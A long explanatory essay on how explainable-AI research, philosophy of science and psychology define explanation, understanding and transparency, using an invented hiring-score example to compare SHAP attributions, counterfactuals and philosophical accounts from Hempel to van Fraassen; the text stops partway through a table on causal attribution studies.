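# What explanation, understanding and transparency mean in explainable AI, in philosophy and in psychology

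## Why do the meanings of these three words matter in explainable AI?

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make AI systems and their outputs intelligible to people. It covers systems ranging from hand-written rules to models that learn from data, and it involves psychologists, philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists. Most of its claims use three words: a method offers an *explanation*, the explanation gives somebody *understanding*, and the system gains *transparency*. Philosophers and psychologists were already arguing about these words before XAI researchers adopted them, and the two disciplines use them differently.

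Explainable AI exists because many AI models are opaque. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score. When a model learns from data, a training procedure sets its internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Anyone with access can see the output for a given input, but the steps in between are too many and too complex to follow. Researchers call such a model a black box. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats opacity as relative to a person. A model is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge about it that they would need, so its developers may be able to follow it when the doctor who uses it cannot.

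### An invented hiring system

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the three words. A company uses an AI system to score job applicants and interviews everyone who scores 60 or above. The system gives each applicant 62, or 46 if they have both a gap in employment and a low result on the company's test.

| Employment gap | Low test result | Score | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62 | Yes |
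| Yes | No | 62 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 62 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 46 | No |

One applicant has both features, scores 46 and is rejected. Neither feature does harm alone, and the applicant would have had an interview if either one had been absent. The rule here is short enough for a reader to check any claim about it. The people in the example don't have the table, so the system is opaque to them.

The applicant wants to know why this application failed. The hiring manager works with the scores every week and wants to know how the system treats gaps and test results in general, to judge when to overrule it. The developer wants to know how the model came to penalise an employment gap combined with a low test result, and whether that is a fault. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, use a similar hiring case and divide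 the needs in much the same way. Their applicant needs to understand a single output, the manager how the system uses information, and the developer how the code works. Suppose all three receive the same true sentence: "The score was 46 because of the employment gap and the low test result." It may be enough for the applicant. The manager could take it to mean that a gap always lowers a score, which is false. The developer learns almost nothing about how to repair the model.

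### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to avoid opacity is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the decision logic of such models as explicit by design and human in scale. A standard example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. The hiring rule would make a very small one, with two questions: is there a gap, and if so, is the test result low? The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible. But nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent of many current models, including the large language models behind chatbots, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

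The most familiar post-hoc methods perform feature attribution, which means they give each input a share of the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) names LIME and SHAP as leading examples. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the case at hand, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over all possible orders. In our example, the applicant with an employment gap and a low test result scores 46, and the point of comparison is an applicant with neither, who scores 62. If the gap is added first, the score stays at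 62, and the low test result then lowers it by 16 points. In the reverse order, the test result changes nothing and the gap lowers the score by 16. The average is −8 for each feature, and the two shares add up to the difference between 62 and 46. These shares are correct by SHAP's rule, but a manager who saw them in a chart could easily conclude that a gap alone lowers an applicant's score by 8 points, when it doesn't change the score at all.

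Other post-hoc methods give counterfactuals, which are statements of what the output would have been if an input had been different ("without the employment gap, the score would have been 62"). Both that statement and the matching one about the test are true.

Many post-hoc methods depend on a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if the surrogate matched the original completely, people could read the original through it, and there would be no black box left to explain. So the surrogate must either differ from the original or match it to an unknown degree. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. The argument is strongest against a surrogate for a whole model. A surrogate such as LIME's only has to match the model near one case, so it can be accurate there and still mislead anyone who applies it to another case.

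### From rule traces to language models

AI programs were hard to explain even before opaque models, when researchers could read every step. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, which reached conclusions by applying if-then rules from human specialists. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, kept a record of the rules it applied and could print them in English. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, show where these records fell short. One MYCIN rule held that a patient with an infection who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. A doctor could see that the program had applied the rule, but not why living in that valley mattered, because the program didn't contain the reason.

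The trace accurately recorded the computation but left out what a doctor might most want to know. William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who worked on explanation in expert systems, called the idea behind such traces the "recap as explanation" myth. Explanations also mattered in practice. Mueller and colleagues cite a list of 15 abilities that doctors might want from a diagnostic system, on which explaining its decisions ranked first and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth. Weak explanations were only part of the reason MYCIN stayed out of the clinic. A consultation also took 20 minutes, and somebody had to type in all the patient's data.

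From the mid-1980s, researchers tried to fit explanations to the person, partly by building tutoring programs that modelled what each student knew. Interest then faded as expert systems declined, and Mueller and colleagues call the years from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". It ended with deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn their own internal representations from data. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, set up an XAI programme that brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream, and the European Union adopted a data protection law that many read as granting a right to an explanation. Learned networks were harder to explain than MYCIN because they contain no rules like the ones its builders had started from, which experts could state in words and the builders only had to turn back into words. Mueller and colleagues expected that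 explainers for these networks might struggle to reach even the standard that researchers had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

MYCIN's traces were stilted, but they recorded what the program had done. When a language model is asked for reasons, it produces a fluent account of its output, often well suited to the reader, but someone has to test separately whether that account is faithful. Researchers now also study the internal computations of these models directly, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and this has moved research somewhat away from practice. Among 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 19% were on mechanistic interpretability and 18% on feature attribution. When they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, about 70% had used feature attribution.

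### The chain from explanation to goals

Most people want an explanation of an AI system for a practical purpose, such as catching discrimination or knowing when to overrule a score. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that good explanations that satisfy users let them form a good mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, and that this model leads them to trust the system to the right degree and perform better with it.

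*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) widens this into a general chain. A method provides explanatory information, a person engages with it and comes to understand the system better, and that understanding affects how far people's goals are met. Circumstances such as time pressure can strengthen or weaken each link. Langer and colleagues sort these people, the stakeholders, into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In the hiring case, the manager is a user, the applicant is an affected party and the company is the deployer. They also drew on more than 100 publications to list 29 goals that XAI is supposed to serve, including fairness, accountability, safety and trust.

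For every goal, Langer and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system meets it and whether people can tell. Understanding mostly helps people tell. A regulator who understood the hiring rule could judge whether it treats people with employment gaps fairly, but understanding the rule would not by itself make it fairer. More understanding can also help some goals while hindering others. A user who learns where a system fails may trust it less, and applicants who knew the rule could disguise a gap. In an earlier experiment by Langer and other colleagues, people who received extra information about an automated personnel selection system found it more transparent but accepted it less.

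The meaning of each link in this chain depends on how its words are defined. For example, Hoffman and colleagues treat explanation as an interaction rather than a property of a statement, so what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs and already knows. In this sense, a SHAP chart that baffles the hiring manager is not an explanation for that manager, and the claim that explanations produce understanding is nearly true by definition. Much of the technical literature instead uses "explanation" for whatever a method outputs, whether or not anyone reads it. The claim is then a prediction about people, and it could be false for any given chart.

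The meaning of "understanding" is no more settled. Langer and colleagues leave the philosophical debate open and list ways of testing for understanding, such as asking people to describe a system or predict its outputs. Hoffman and colleagues also offer a questionnaire on satisfaction, which they define as how far users *feel* that they understand. People can feel that they understand a system and still predict its outputs wrongly. A manager who trusts the −8 and −8 chart may feel well informed but predict 54 for an applicant with a gap and a good test result, when the system gives 62. Speith and colleagues call the lack of clarity about understanding a roadblock for the field, and it also affects law. They point out that the proposal for the European AI Act appeals to sufficient understanding without reflecting how much this requirement varies with who has to understand what.

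Papers place "transparency" at different points in the chain. Langer and colleagues list it among the goals, with the description "Have transparent systems", and hold that people must understand a system before they can perceive it as transparent, which puts transparency at the end. Afroogh and colleagues define it as a property of a model whose internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible. By this definition, a model is transparent before anyone explains it, and no post-hoc method could add to its transparency.

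### How far the definitions vary, and how rarely anyone tests the chain

Reviews of the literature show that this looseness is widespread. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, collected 100 articles that report studies with users and compared the wording of their definitions. Definitions of "explanation" focused on content, such as reasons, features and justifications, while definitions of "XAI" included aims, such as transparency and trust. Counting words is a crude way to compare concepts, and most of the counts are small. Still, "understand" is among the few prominent words common to the definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI". The field uses understanding to define its other terms without settling what understanding means.

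Specialists disagree even about the names of their own subject. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews about AI that works with language. In 10 of 15 interviews, "interpretability" meant understanding the model itself, including its internals, rather than any particular output, while "explainability" was the broader term. Its literature review found that some papers treat the words as synonyms and others distinguish them, but those that distinguish them don't agree on what each word means. Researchers can define the words for a single paper, but few do so precisely. Moshkovitz and colleagues found formal definitions of what an explanation should achieve in only 11% of the 617 papers they reviewed, while 77% proposed a new method. These figures are approximate because they used a language model to read the papers, and it agreed with a human reader on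 88% of a sample of 25 answers.

Tests with people are scarce too. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on XAI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human participants, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. That figure is probably too low. The search looked for words such as "user" next to words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at about 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the papers in their sample, and an earlier survey of 300 conference papers put the share at one in five. A tenth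 to a fifth seems a fair guess for the leading technical conferences, and the share is higher in research on human-computer interaction. On any of these counts, most technical papers in XAI assume that explanation leads to understanding without testing it.

Missing definitions also cause a problem when a test asks people questions. Many of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues read amounted to a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Participants had to decide for themselves what "explainable" means.

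## What does philosophy count as an explanation?

Philosophers of science have mostly studied explanations that answer a why-question, either why an event happened or why a pattern holds. They call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and what explains it the *explanans*. In the hiring example, the explanandum might be that the applicant scored 46, and the explanans is whatever belongs after "because". Explaining a decision can also mean justifying it, which is a different activity. The accounts below don't cover justification, though the applicant may well want to know why a score of 46 was fair.

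A statement can be true of something without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how the species came to look that way. Philosophers disagree about what else an explanation needs.

### Deduction from laws

The modern debate begins with a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. On their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), an explanation is an argument in which a statement of what is to be explained (the explanandum) follows logically from a set of premises (the explanans). The premises must all be true, and they must include at least one law of nature that the deduction needs.

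| | Schema | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | One or more laws | Every applicant with an employment gap and a low test result scores 46. |
| Premise | Particular circumstances | This applicant has an employment gap and a low test result. |
| Conclusion | Explanandum | This applicant scores 46. |

The schema rests on the idea that people understand an event once they see that, given the laws, they should have expected it. When the laws are only statistical, Hempel required them to make the event highly probable.

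The hiring rule isn't obviously a law. Hempel contrasted "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which is a law, with "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which is true by accident and doesn't explain why any member is bald. He never found a satisfactory way to define the difference, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. The hiring rule falls between the two. Unlike the sentence about the school board, it covers people who haven't applied yet, but the company could abolish it by retraining the model. Mendel's law of segregation raises a similar problem, because it has exceptions but biologists still use it in explanations. If we are equally lenient with the hiring rule, the argument in the table passes.

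Bad explanations also pass this test. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction seems to explain the length. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The hiring rule can be run backwards in the same way. Every applicant who scores 46 has an employment gap, this applicant scores 46, and so this applicant has an employment gap. Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, so someone who saw only the score could work out that there was a gap. The score doesn't explain the gap, though an illness or a year spent caring for a parent might. Philosophers call this the asymmetry problem, because explanations usually run in only one direction even when the deduction works in both.

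Irrelevant premises cause a second problem. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so we can deduce that he won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Likewise, every brown-eyed applicant with a gap and a low test result scores 46, but eye colour doesn't affect the score.

Some XAI methods produce deductions of this kind and avoid both problems by design. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes "abductive explanations", which are minimal sets of input values that suffice for the model's output. A minimal set leaves out the applicant's brown eyes, and the method reasons only from inputs to outputs. For the rejected applicant, it would return the gap together with the low test result. An applicant with no gap and a good test result scores 62 and has two correct explanations,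 because either feature alone guarantees that score.

### Causes

The natural diagnosis is that explanations cite causes, and the flagpole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Hempel would not have found this very helpful, since he wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws rather than take it for granted. Salmon tried twice to identify the missing causal ingredient.

His first attempt, in 1971, used statistics. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a population A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A), that is, if learning C changes the probability of B. To explain an outcome, one divides the population into groups with different probabilities of that outcome, stops when no further division makes a difference, and says which group the case belongs to. In the hiring example there are two groups: applicants with both features, who all score 46, and everyone else. Eye colour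 is left out because it doesn't change the probabilities. But this relevance is symmetric. If a gap makes a score of 46 more likely, then a score of 46 makes a gap more likely, so the asymmetry problem remains. Statistical relevance also can't always distinguish causal structures. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, the pattern of relevance is the same as if Y caused both X and Z.

In 1984 Salmon turned to physical processes, arguing that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball, for example, stays scuffed as it flies. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a dent in it vanishes unless somebody keeps making it. Processes interact when they meet and change each other, as two cars do in a collision. This account handles the flagpole case well, because light passes the pole on its way to the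 ground and nothing travels from the shadow back to the pole.

However, the problem of irrelevance returns in an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A billiards player chalks a cue and strikes the cue ball, which hits the eight ball. Some chalk passes from the cue to the cue ball to the eight ball, along the same causal processes as the momentum, but only the momentum explains why the eight ball moved. Similarly, a trace of every electrical signal in the computer that scored the applicant would include signals that encode the applicant's phone number, and nothing in the trace would single out the two features that mattered. The employment gap raises another problem because it is an absence, and it is hard to see what physical process could start from an absence.

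### Interventions

On James Woodward's interventionist account (2003), C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is an idealised experiment, a change to C that can affect E only by way of C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) says that an explanation requires a true causal generalisation linking C to E. The actual value of E must follow from this generalisation and the actual value of C. The generalisation must also show how E would have been different if C had been different, which means it answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

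The hiring rule does well by this standard. It gives the applicant's score of 46, and it also shows that the score would have been 62 without the employment gap, the low test result or both. Eye colour is irrelevant because changing it doesn't change the score. The standard also avoids the asymmetry problem. If a clerk deletes the gap from the application and runs the model again, the score changes, but if the clerk overwrites the 46 with a 62, the gap is still there.

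Interventionist explanations come in degrees, because the generalisations they rely on hold over wider or narrower ranges. Hooke's law describes a spring only within a limited range of stretching. A LIME surrogate has a very narrow range, since we can use it to answer what-if questions only about cases close to one applicant.

Redundant causes are the standard difficulty. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it if the other had missed. If either person hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, although one of the rocks did break it. The hiring system has a similar redundancy, because neither a gap in employment nor a low test result lowers the score alone. If we naively added one at a time to an applicant with neither, we would conclude that the unbroken employment record and the good test result didn't affect the score. Woodward's full account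 handles this by letting the investigator hold other factors at values they didn't actually have. With the test result set to low, adding a gap lowers the score by 16 points, so the gap is a cause of the score.

The clerk changes only an entry in the model's input. An applicant who had really stayed in work might also have got more practice and done better on the test. The table of scores is enough to show how the model responds to the changed entry, but we would need evidence about people to know how staying in work would have affected the applicant.

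### Mechanisms

An interventionist can accept a correct account of how outputs depend on inputs as an explanation. For Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, whose paper on mechanisms appeared in 2000, an explanation must also describe the mechanism behind that dependence. A mechanism consists of entities and their activities, organised so that they produce the phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation of a nerve impulse describes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side and the order in which the channels open and close. A clinical trial, by contrast, can establish that a drug works without identifying its mechanism.

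The table of hiring scores is like the clinical trial. At least two programs could produce it. One is a decision tree that checks for the gap and then the test. Another counts how many of the two features are present, subtracts one, and takes 16 points off the score if the result is above zero. The applicant has no reason to care which program the company runs, but the developer can't repair the system without knowing. Schuster and Boge (2025) similarly require a trustworthy explanation in XAI to reflect the processes on which the prediction depends. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of XAI that most obviously tries to provide such explanations.

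Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver called the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it didn't specify how ion channels open and close at the molecular level. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens, for instance, would keep only the parts of a causal story that make a difference to the outcome. To explain why a window broke, rather than exactly how, we can leave out most facts about the rock's path. By this standard, even a complete list of a neural network's weights would be a poor answer to the applicant's question.

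Some explanations in the life sciences also appear not to be mechanistic, because they cite the overall shape of a network rather than the activities of its parts. Mechanists can broaden the definition of "mechanism" to cover these cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that their accounts may then lose what made them distinctive.

### Unification

Philip Kitcher, building on work by Michael Friedman, held that science explains by unifying, and that the best explanations belong to the set of arguments that derives the most facts from the fewest patterns. On this view, Newton's theory explains the tides and the moon's orbit partly because it derives both in the same way. The hiring rule unifies on a small scale, since it replaces a separate explanation for each applicant with one sentence that yields every score. That suits the manager, who wants to know how the system treats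 people in general.

Kitcher thought unification could solve the asymmetry problem too. We already derive the heights of flagpoles from how they were built, and that pattern also covers poles that cast no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would require another pattern and yield no new conclusions. Similarly, illness and redundancy account for employment gaps even among people who have never heard of this company, so we don't need a pattern that derives gaps from scores.

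The standard objection to treating explanation as unification uses Newton's theory. Astronomers can calculate where Mars was last year from where it is now, with the same laws and the same kind of argument they use to calculate where it will be next year. The two calculations unify equally well, but the present position of Mars doesn't explain its past position. So unification may help make an explanation good without determining which fact explains which.

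### Questions and contexts

Bas van Fraassen (1980) started with the person asking for an explanation, which he defined as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact to be explained. The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives to that fact. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer.

Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did I score 46 when my friend scored 62?" If the friend also has an employment gap but did well on the test, the answer is the test result. If the friend also did badly on the test but has no gap, the answer is the gap. Each answer is correct for its own comparison and wrong for the other. Psychologists have found that everyday why-questions usually contain a contrast like this, often unspoken. The relevance relation also varies. A developer who asks why the applicant scored 46 may want an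 answer about the training data rather than the application.

On this view, even the asymmetry of explanation depends on context. Van Fraassen told a story in which a man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a particular spot. In this case, he argued, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. A critic can answer that the height is instead explained by the builder's plan, which came before the tower.

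Kitcher and Salmon raised the more serious objection that if nothing restricts the relevance relation, anything can explain anything. Somebody who thinks that the positions of the planets are relevant can "explain" the date of a president's death by astrology. This is a practical worry for XAI because a company could choose a notion of relevance that makes its system look reasonable.

A theory can keep much of van Fraassen's insight and avoid this problem. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory is thoroughly pragmatic only if explanations have a contextual element that can't be removed by making the context explicit. In the hiring case, the contextual element seems removable. Once the applicant has named the friend, the table of scores settles the answer, and the applicant's interests no longer affect it.

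### What a Shapley value answers

The calculation behind SHAP's −8 and −8 shows why the applicant can't learn from these shares what would happen if one of the two features were absent.

Write v for the score with a given set of features present. The baseline is an applicant with neither feature, so v(neither) = 62, v(gap) = 62, v(low test) = 62 and v(both) = 46. With n features, the change that a feature makes on joining a particular group of k others gets the weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, which is the proportion of orders in which exactly those k come first. With two features, both weights are ½:

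Share of the gap = ½ × [v(gap) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(low test)]

= ½ × [62 − 62] + ½ × [46 − 62] = −8

The calculation for the low test result is the same with the names swapped. A shorter calculation is also possible, because Shapley's rule requires that the shares add up to the total change, here 46 − 62 = −16, and that features with interchangeable roles get equal shares. Each feature therefore gets half of −16, which is −8.

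The shorter route makes the limitation easy to see, because it uses only the two end points and the symmetry of the rule. Any scoring rule that treats the two features alike, gives 62 to an applicant with neither and gives 46 to an applicant with both will produce the same attributions. Here are three such rules:

| Scoring rule | Neither | Gap only | Low test only | Both | Share of each feature | Effect of removing one feature from "both" |
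|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only for the combination (the actual system) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 46 | −8 | +16, interview |
| Each feature costs 8 points | 62 | 54 | 54 | 46 | −8 | +8, still rejected |
| Either feature triggers the full penalty | 62 | 46 | 46 | 46 | −8 | 0, still rejected |

So an applicant who sees only the two attributions can't tell whether they would have got an interview without the gap. The attributions divide the applicant's 16-point difference from the baseline between the two features. An interventionist explanation gives the score the applicant would have had if one feature had changed and the other had stayed the same. Under the actual rule, removing either feature adds 16 points. The two effects add up to 32 points, twice the applicant's difference from the baseline. This isn't an error, because the effects of separate interventions aren't shares of a total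 and don't have to add up to one.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with a gap and a good test result, the gap gets 0 and the low test result gets −16. Users of SHAP often use an average over many cases as the baseline instead. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, the average score would be 58 and each feature would get −6. In van Fraassen's terms, the baseline supplies the contrast, so readers need to know the baseline to know which question a chart answers.

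Shapley values can still be useful to an interventionist, because each bracket in the derivation compares two scores that differ in one feature, which is the comparison Woodward asks for. Averaging the brackets discards these individual comparisons. This applicant would learn more from the four scores than from the two shares, although listing every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows.

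### Facts, statements and acts

Philosophers may mean different kinds of thing by "explanation". Salmon defended what he called an ontic view, which holds that explanations are things or structures in the world. He contrasted it with epistemic views, such as Hempel's, which hold that explanations are representations of the world. "Explanation" can also mean the act of explaining something to another person. Van Fraassen's focus on questions and answers is close to this use, as is Hoffman and colleagues' view that explanation is an interaction.

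Before anybody has said anything to the rejected applicant, an explanation already exists in the ontic sense, because the system has a rule and the applicant has the two features. In the epistemic sense, there is no explanation until somebody writes down the rule or produces a chart. In the sense of an act, there is none until somebody tells the applicant. "This decision has an explanation" could therefore be true in one sense and false in the other two. Faithfulness applies only to representations, such as the chart, because the model's own computation can't misdescribe anything.

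Peter Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" containing all the causal and lawful information relevant to an event. On his view, everyday explanations work by conveying part of this text. The idea is appealing for AI because something like the ideal text exists, in the form of a complete record of the computation and of the training that led to it. But the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out two problems. Railton's view counts the claim that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long in English as an explanation, because it gives some information about the text. It is also hard to see how a text that nobody has read could help anybody understand.

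### Do the outputs of XAI methods qualify?

Philosophers disagree about whether XAI methods produce explanations in any of these senses. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) lists philosophers on both sides. The sceptics include Andrés Páez, Maya Krishnan and Stefan Buijsman, who argue that the outputs are nothing like the claims that make up an explanation in philosophy. A heat map over an image's pixels, for example, is not a statement from which anything follows. Mattioli and colleagues report that Juan Durán also denies that current XAI models give genuine explanations.

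Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a neural network that classifies images already has a deductive-nomological explanation. The explanation lists the weights attached to every node and the routes that information takes, and adds the "law" that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The output follows from these premises. In slides for a talk on their paper, Boge and Mosig object that this is sketchy and doesn't correspond to what XAI methods actually do. Their objection seems right, because the argument establishes that an explanation of Hempel's kind exists for any network, but we learn little from it about SHAP or LIME. Hempel's conditions are also a weak guide to what people need, since this explanation meets them even though nobody could read the list of weights and routes.

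Buijsman objects more specifically that counterfactual methods present individual counterfactuals without a general rule behind them, and so don't really explain how an algorithm works. In the hiring case, "without the gap, the score would have been 62" answers one what-if question. It is compatible with the actual rule, but also with a rule that ignores the test and deducts 16 points for every gap. Adding the matching counterfactual about the test excludes that second rule. Woodward's account implies that the pair explains more than the single counterfactual, and that the full rule explains more than the pair. So the disagreement is partly about how much of the rule a method must reveal to count as explaining the algorithm.

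Mattioli and colleagues find historical parallels between explainable AI and the philosophy of explanation. Expert systems such as MYCIN derived conclusions from rules, much as Hempel's account derives events from laws. Later methods summarise statistical associations between features and outputs, much like Salmon's first account, and counterfactual methods resemble Woodward's account. The paper also compares global explanations, which cover a whole model, with Kitcher's top-down approach, and local explanations, which cover one output, with bottom-up accounts of mechanisms. The parallel between local explanations and mechanisms is weak, because a SHAP chart for one applicant is local but doesn't show the parts of the model or how they work together.

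Sorting methods by their names or their mathematics can mislead. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines what the original papers on well-known methods assume about explanation. Four of the methods are variations on one technique, which measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in each part of the input. The basic version treats these sensitivities as the explanation. Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation instead defines an explanation as a set of contributions that add up to the output, and the evidence offered for it was largely that the resulting images looked sensible. Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a reference point. The paper's labels for these positions, which run from "logical positivist" to "postmodern", are a stretch, but it makes the useful observation that a small technical change can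 alter what a method's result is supposed to explain.

Boge and Mosig argue that XAI outputs typically aren't explanations, but can help researchers arrive at one when combined with background knowledge. A method also need not belong to a single philosophical account of explanation, since the same Shapley values might help one scientist find a mechanism and another find a law-like regularity. They also distinguish explaining a model from explaining the part of the world that the model has learned about. Particle physicists, for instance, removed certain physical information from a network's training data, and its performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using that information, but not how it had stored or processed it.

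Their main demand is that explanations reached with the help of XAI should be testable, as scientific explanations are. Otherwise they risk becoming "just-so stories", like the tales some evolutionary biologists have told about the usefulness of every trait. They borrow a measure of explanatory power from Jonah Schupbach. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, and taking existing background knowledge for granted, it is

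[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The measure of how well a hypothesis H explains evidence E runs from −1, where H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, where H perfectly explains E. A good way to test rival hypotheses is to look for evidence that only one of them explains.

The three scoring rules share the attributions −8 and −8, so the chart cannot distinguish them, but one more run of the model can. Suppose the rules are the only candidates and are equally likely at the start. The manager runs the model on an applicant with a gap and a good test result. The rules predict 62, 54 and 46, and the model returns 62, the score predicted by the rule that penalises only the combination. For that rule, P(H | E) is 1 and P(H | not E) is 0, so its explanatory power is 1. For each rival, the probabilities are 0 and ½, so its explanatory power is −1.

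Real tests are rarely this clear-cut. Boge and Mosig's slides describe a model that predicts whether a chemical compound acts on one biological target or two. An XAI method picked out parts of the molecules that mattered to the predictions, and the researchers hypothesized that caffeine and coumarin structures cause compounds to act on two targets. The XAI output alone could only show what the model relied on, so the hypothesis needed other evidence. The researchers found some in the existing literature, though it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would provide.

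Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, centre their method on testing, inspired by van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. In this philosophy of science, a theory must agree with everything observable but need not be true about what lies behind the observations. They build a surrogate that must match the black box on every recorded case, and an algorithm revises the surrogate whenever a new case contradicts it. In the hiring example, a surrogate built only from applicants with at most one of the two features could predict 62 for everyone and be adequate, but it would have to be revised after the first applicant who scored 46.

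Müller and colleagues treat the surrogate not as an explanation but as a theory from which people with different questions can draw different explanations. This fits van Fraassen's view that an explanation answers a particular question, and it avoids claiming to have found the model's hidden reasoning. The drawback is that the surrogate isn't guaranteed to hold for cases nobody has recorded. Their working example is modest, a neural network that classifies rows in a table, and they assume that the black box never changes.

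## What does psychology count as an explanation?

While philosophers ask what makes an explanation correct, psychologists mostly study how people arrive at explanations, which causes they mention, which explanations satisfy them, and what they learn by explaining. For this purpose, an explanation is roughly whatever a person offers or accepts as an answer to a why-question. It doesn't have to be true, since psychologists can also study why someone found a false explanation convincing.

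In the hiring example, Woodward's what-if questions pick out the employment gap and the low test result equally. We can't use them to predict whether a recruiter limited to one sentence would mention the gap, the test result or both, but psychologists have evidence about that.

### Process, product and exchange

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo notes that "explanation" can refer to a process or to its product. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of social science research on explanation, divides the process in two. In the cognitive process, a person works out the causes of an event and selects some of them, and the resulting explanation is the product. In the social process, that person passes this knowledge to someone else, who should end up knowing enough to understand the causes.

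Suppose a developer does the cognitive work of running the hiring model on altered applications and finding that the gap and the low test result matter together. The developer then writes a sentence for the applicant, which is the product, and a recruiter discusses it with the applicant, which is the social exchange. Even if the developer does everything right, the applicant could still misread the sentence.

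People have to select causes because even simple events have so many. Miller cites a diagram of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram contains more than 20 events and 30 causes.

When people can't observe an event's causes, they use abductive reasoning, which means thinking of hypotheses that would account for the event and accepting the best one. Miller argues that a system explaining its own decision can skip this step because the causes are known for certain. That is true of an expert system that records its rules, but less true of LIME, whose output is a kind of hypothesis about the model.

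### Why people cite the unusual cause

A lower speed, a lighter load or a straight rail might each have prevented a train crash, but people asked for the cause will usually mention only the bent rail. John Stuart Mill thought this choice was capricious, while the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought it was systematic. On their view, we compare the crash with the normal case, in which the train runs at that speed with that load and doesn't crash, and call the abnormal condition the cause.

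Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, turned this idea into a psychological theory and tested it in two experiments. Earlier researchers had assumed that people look for whatever varies along with the event. They would describe an event and add whether other people do the same thing, whether this person does it in other situations, and whether it has happened before. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, describes two of the events that participants had to explain:

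| | Dancing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Ralph trips over Linda while dancing | Sally buys something at the supermarket |
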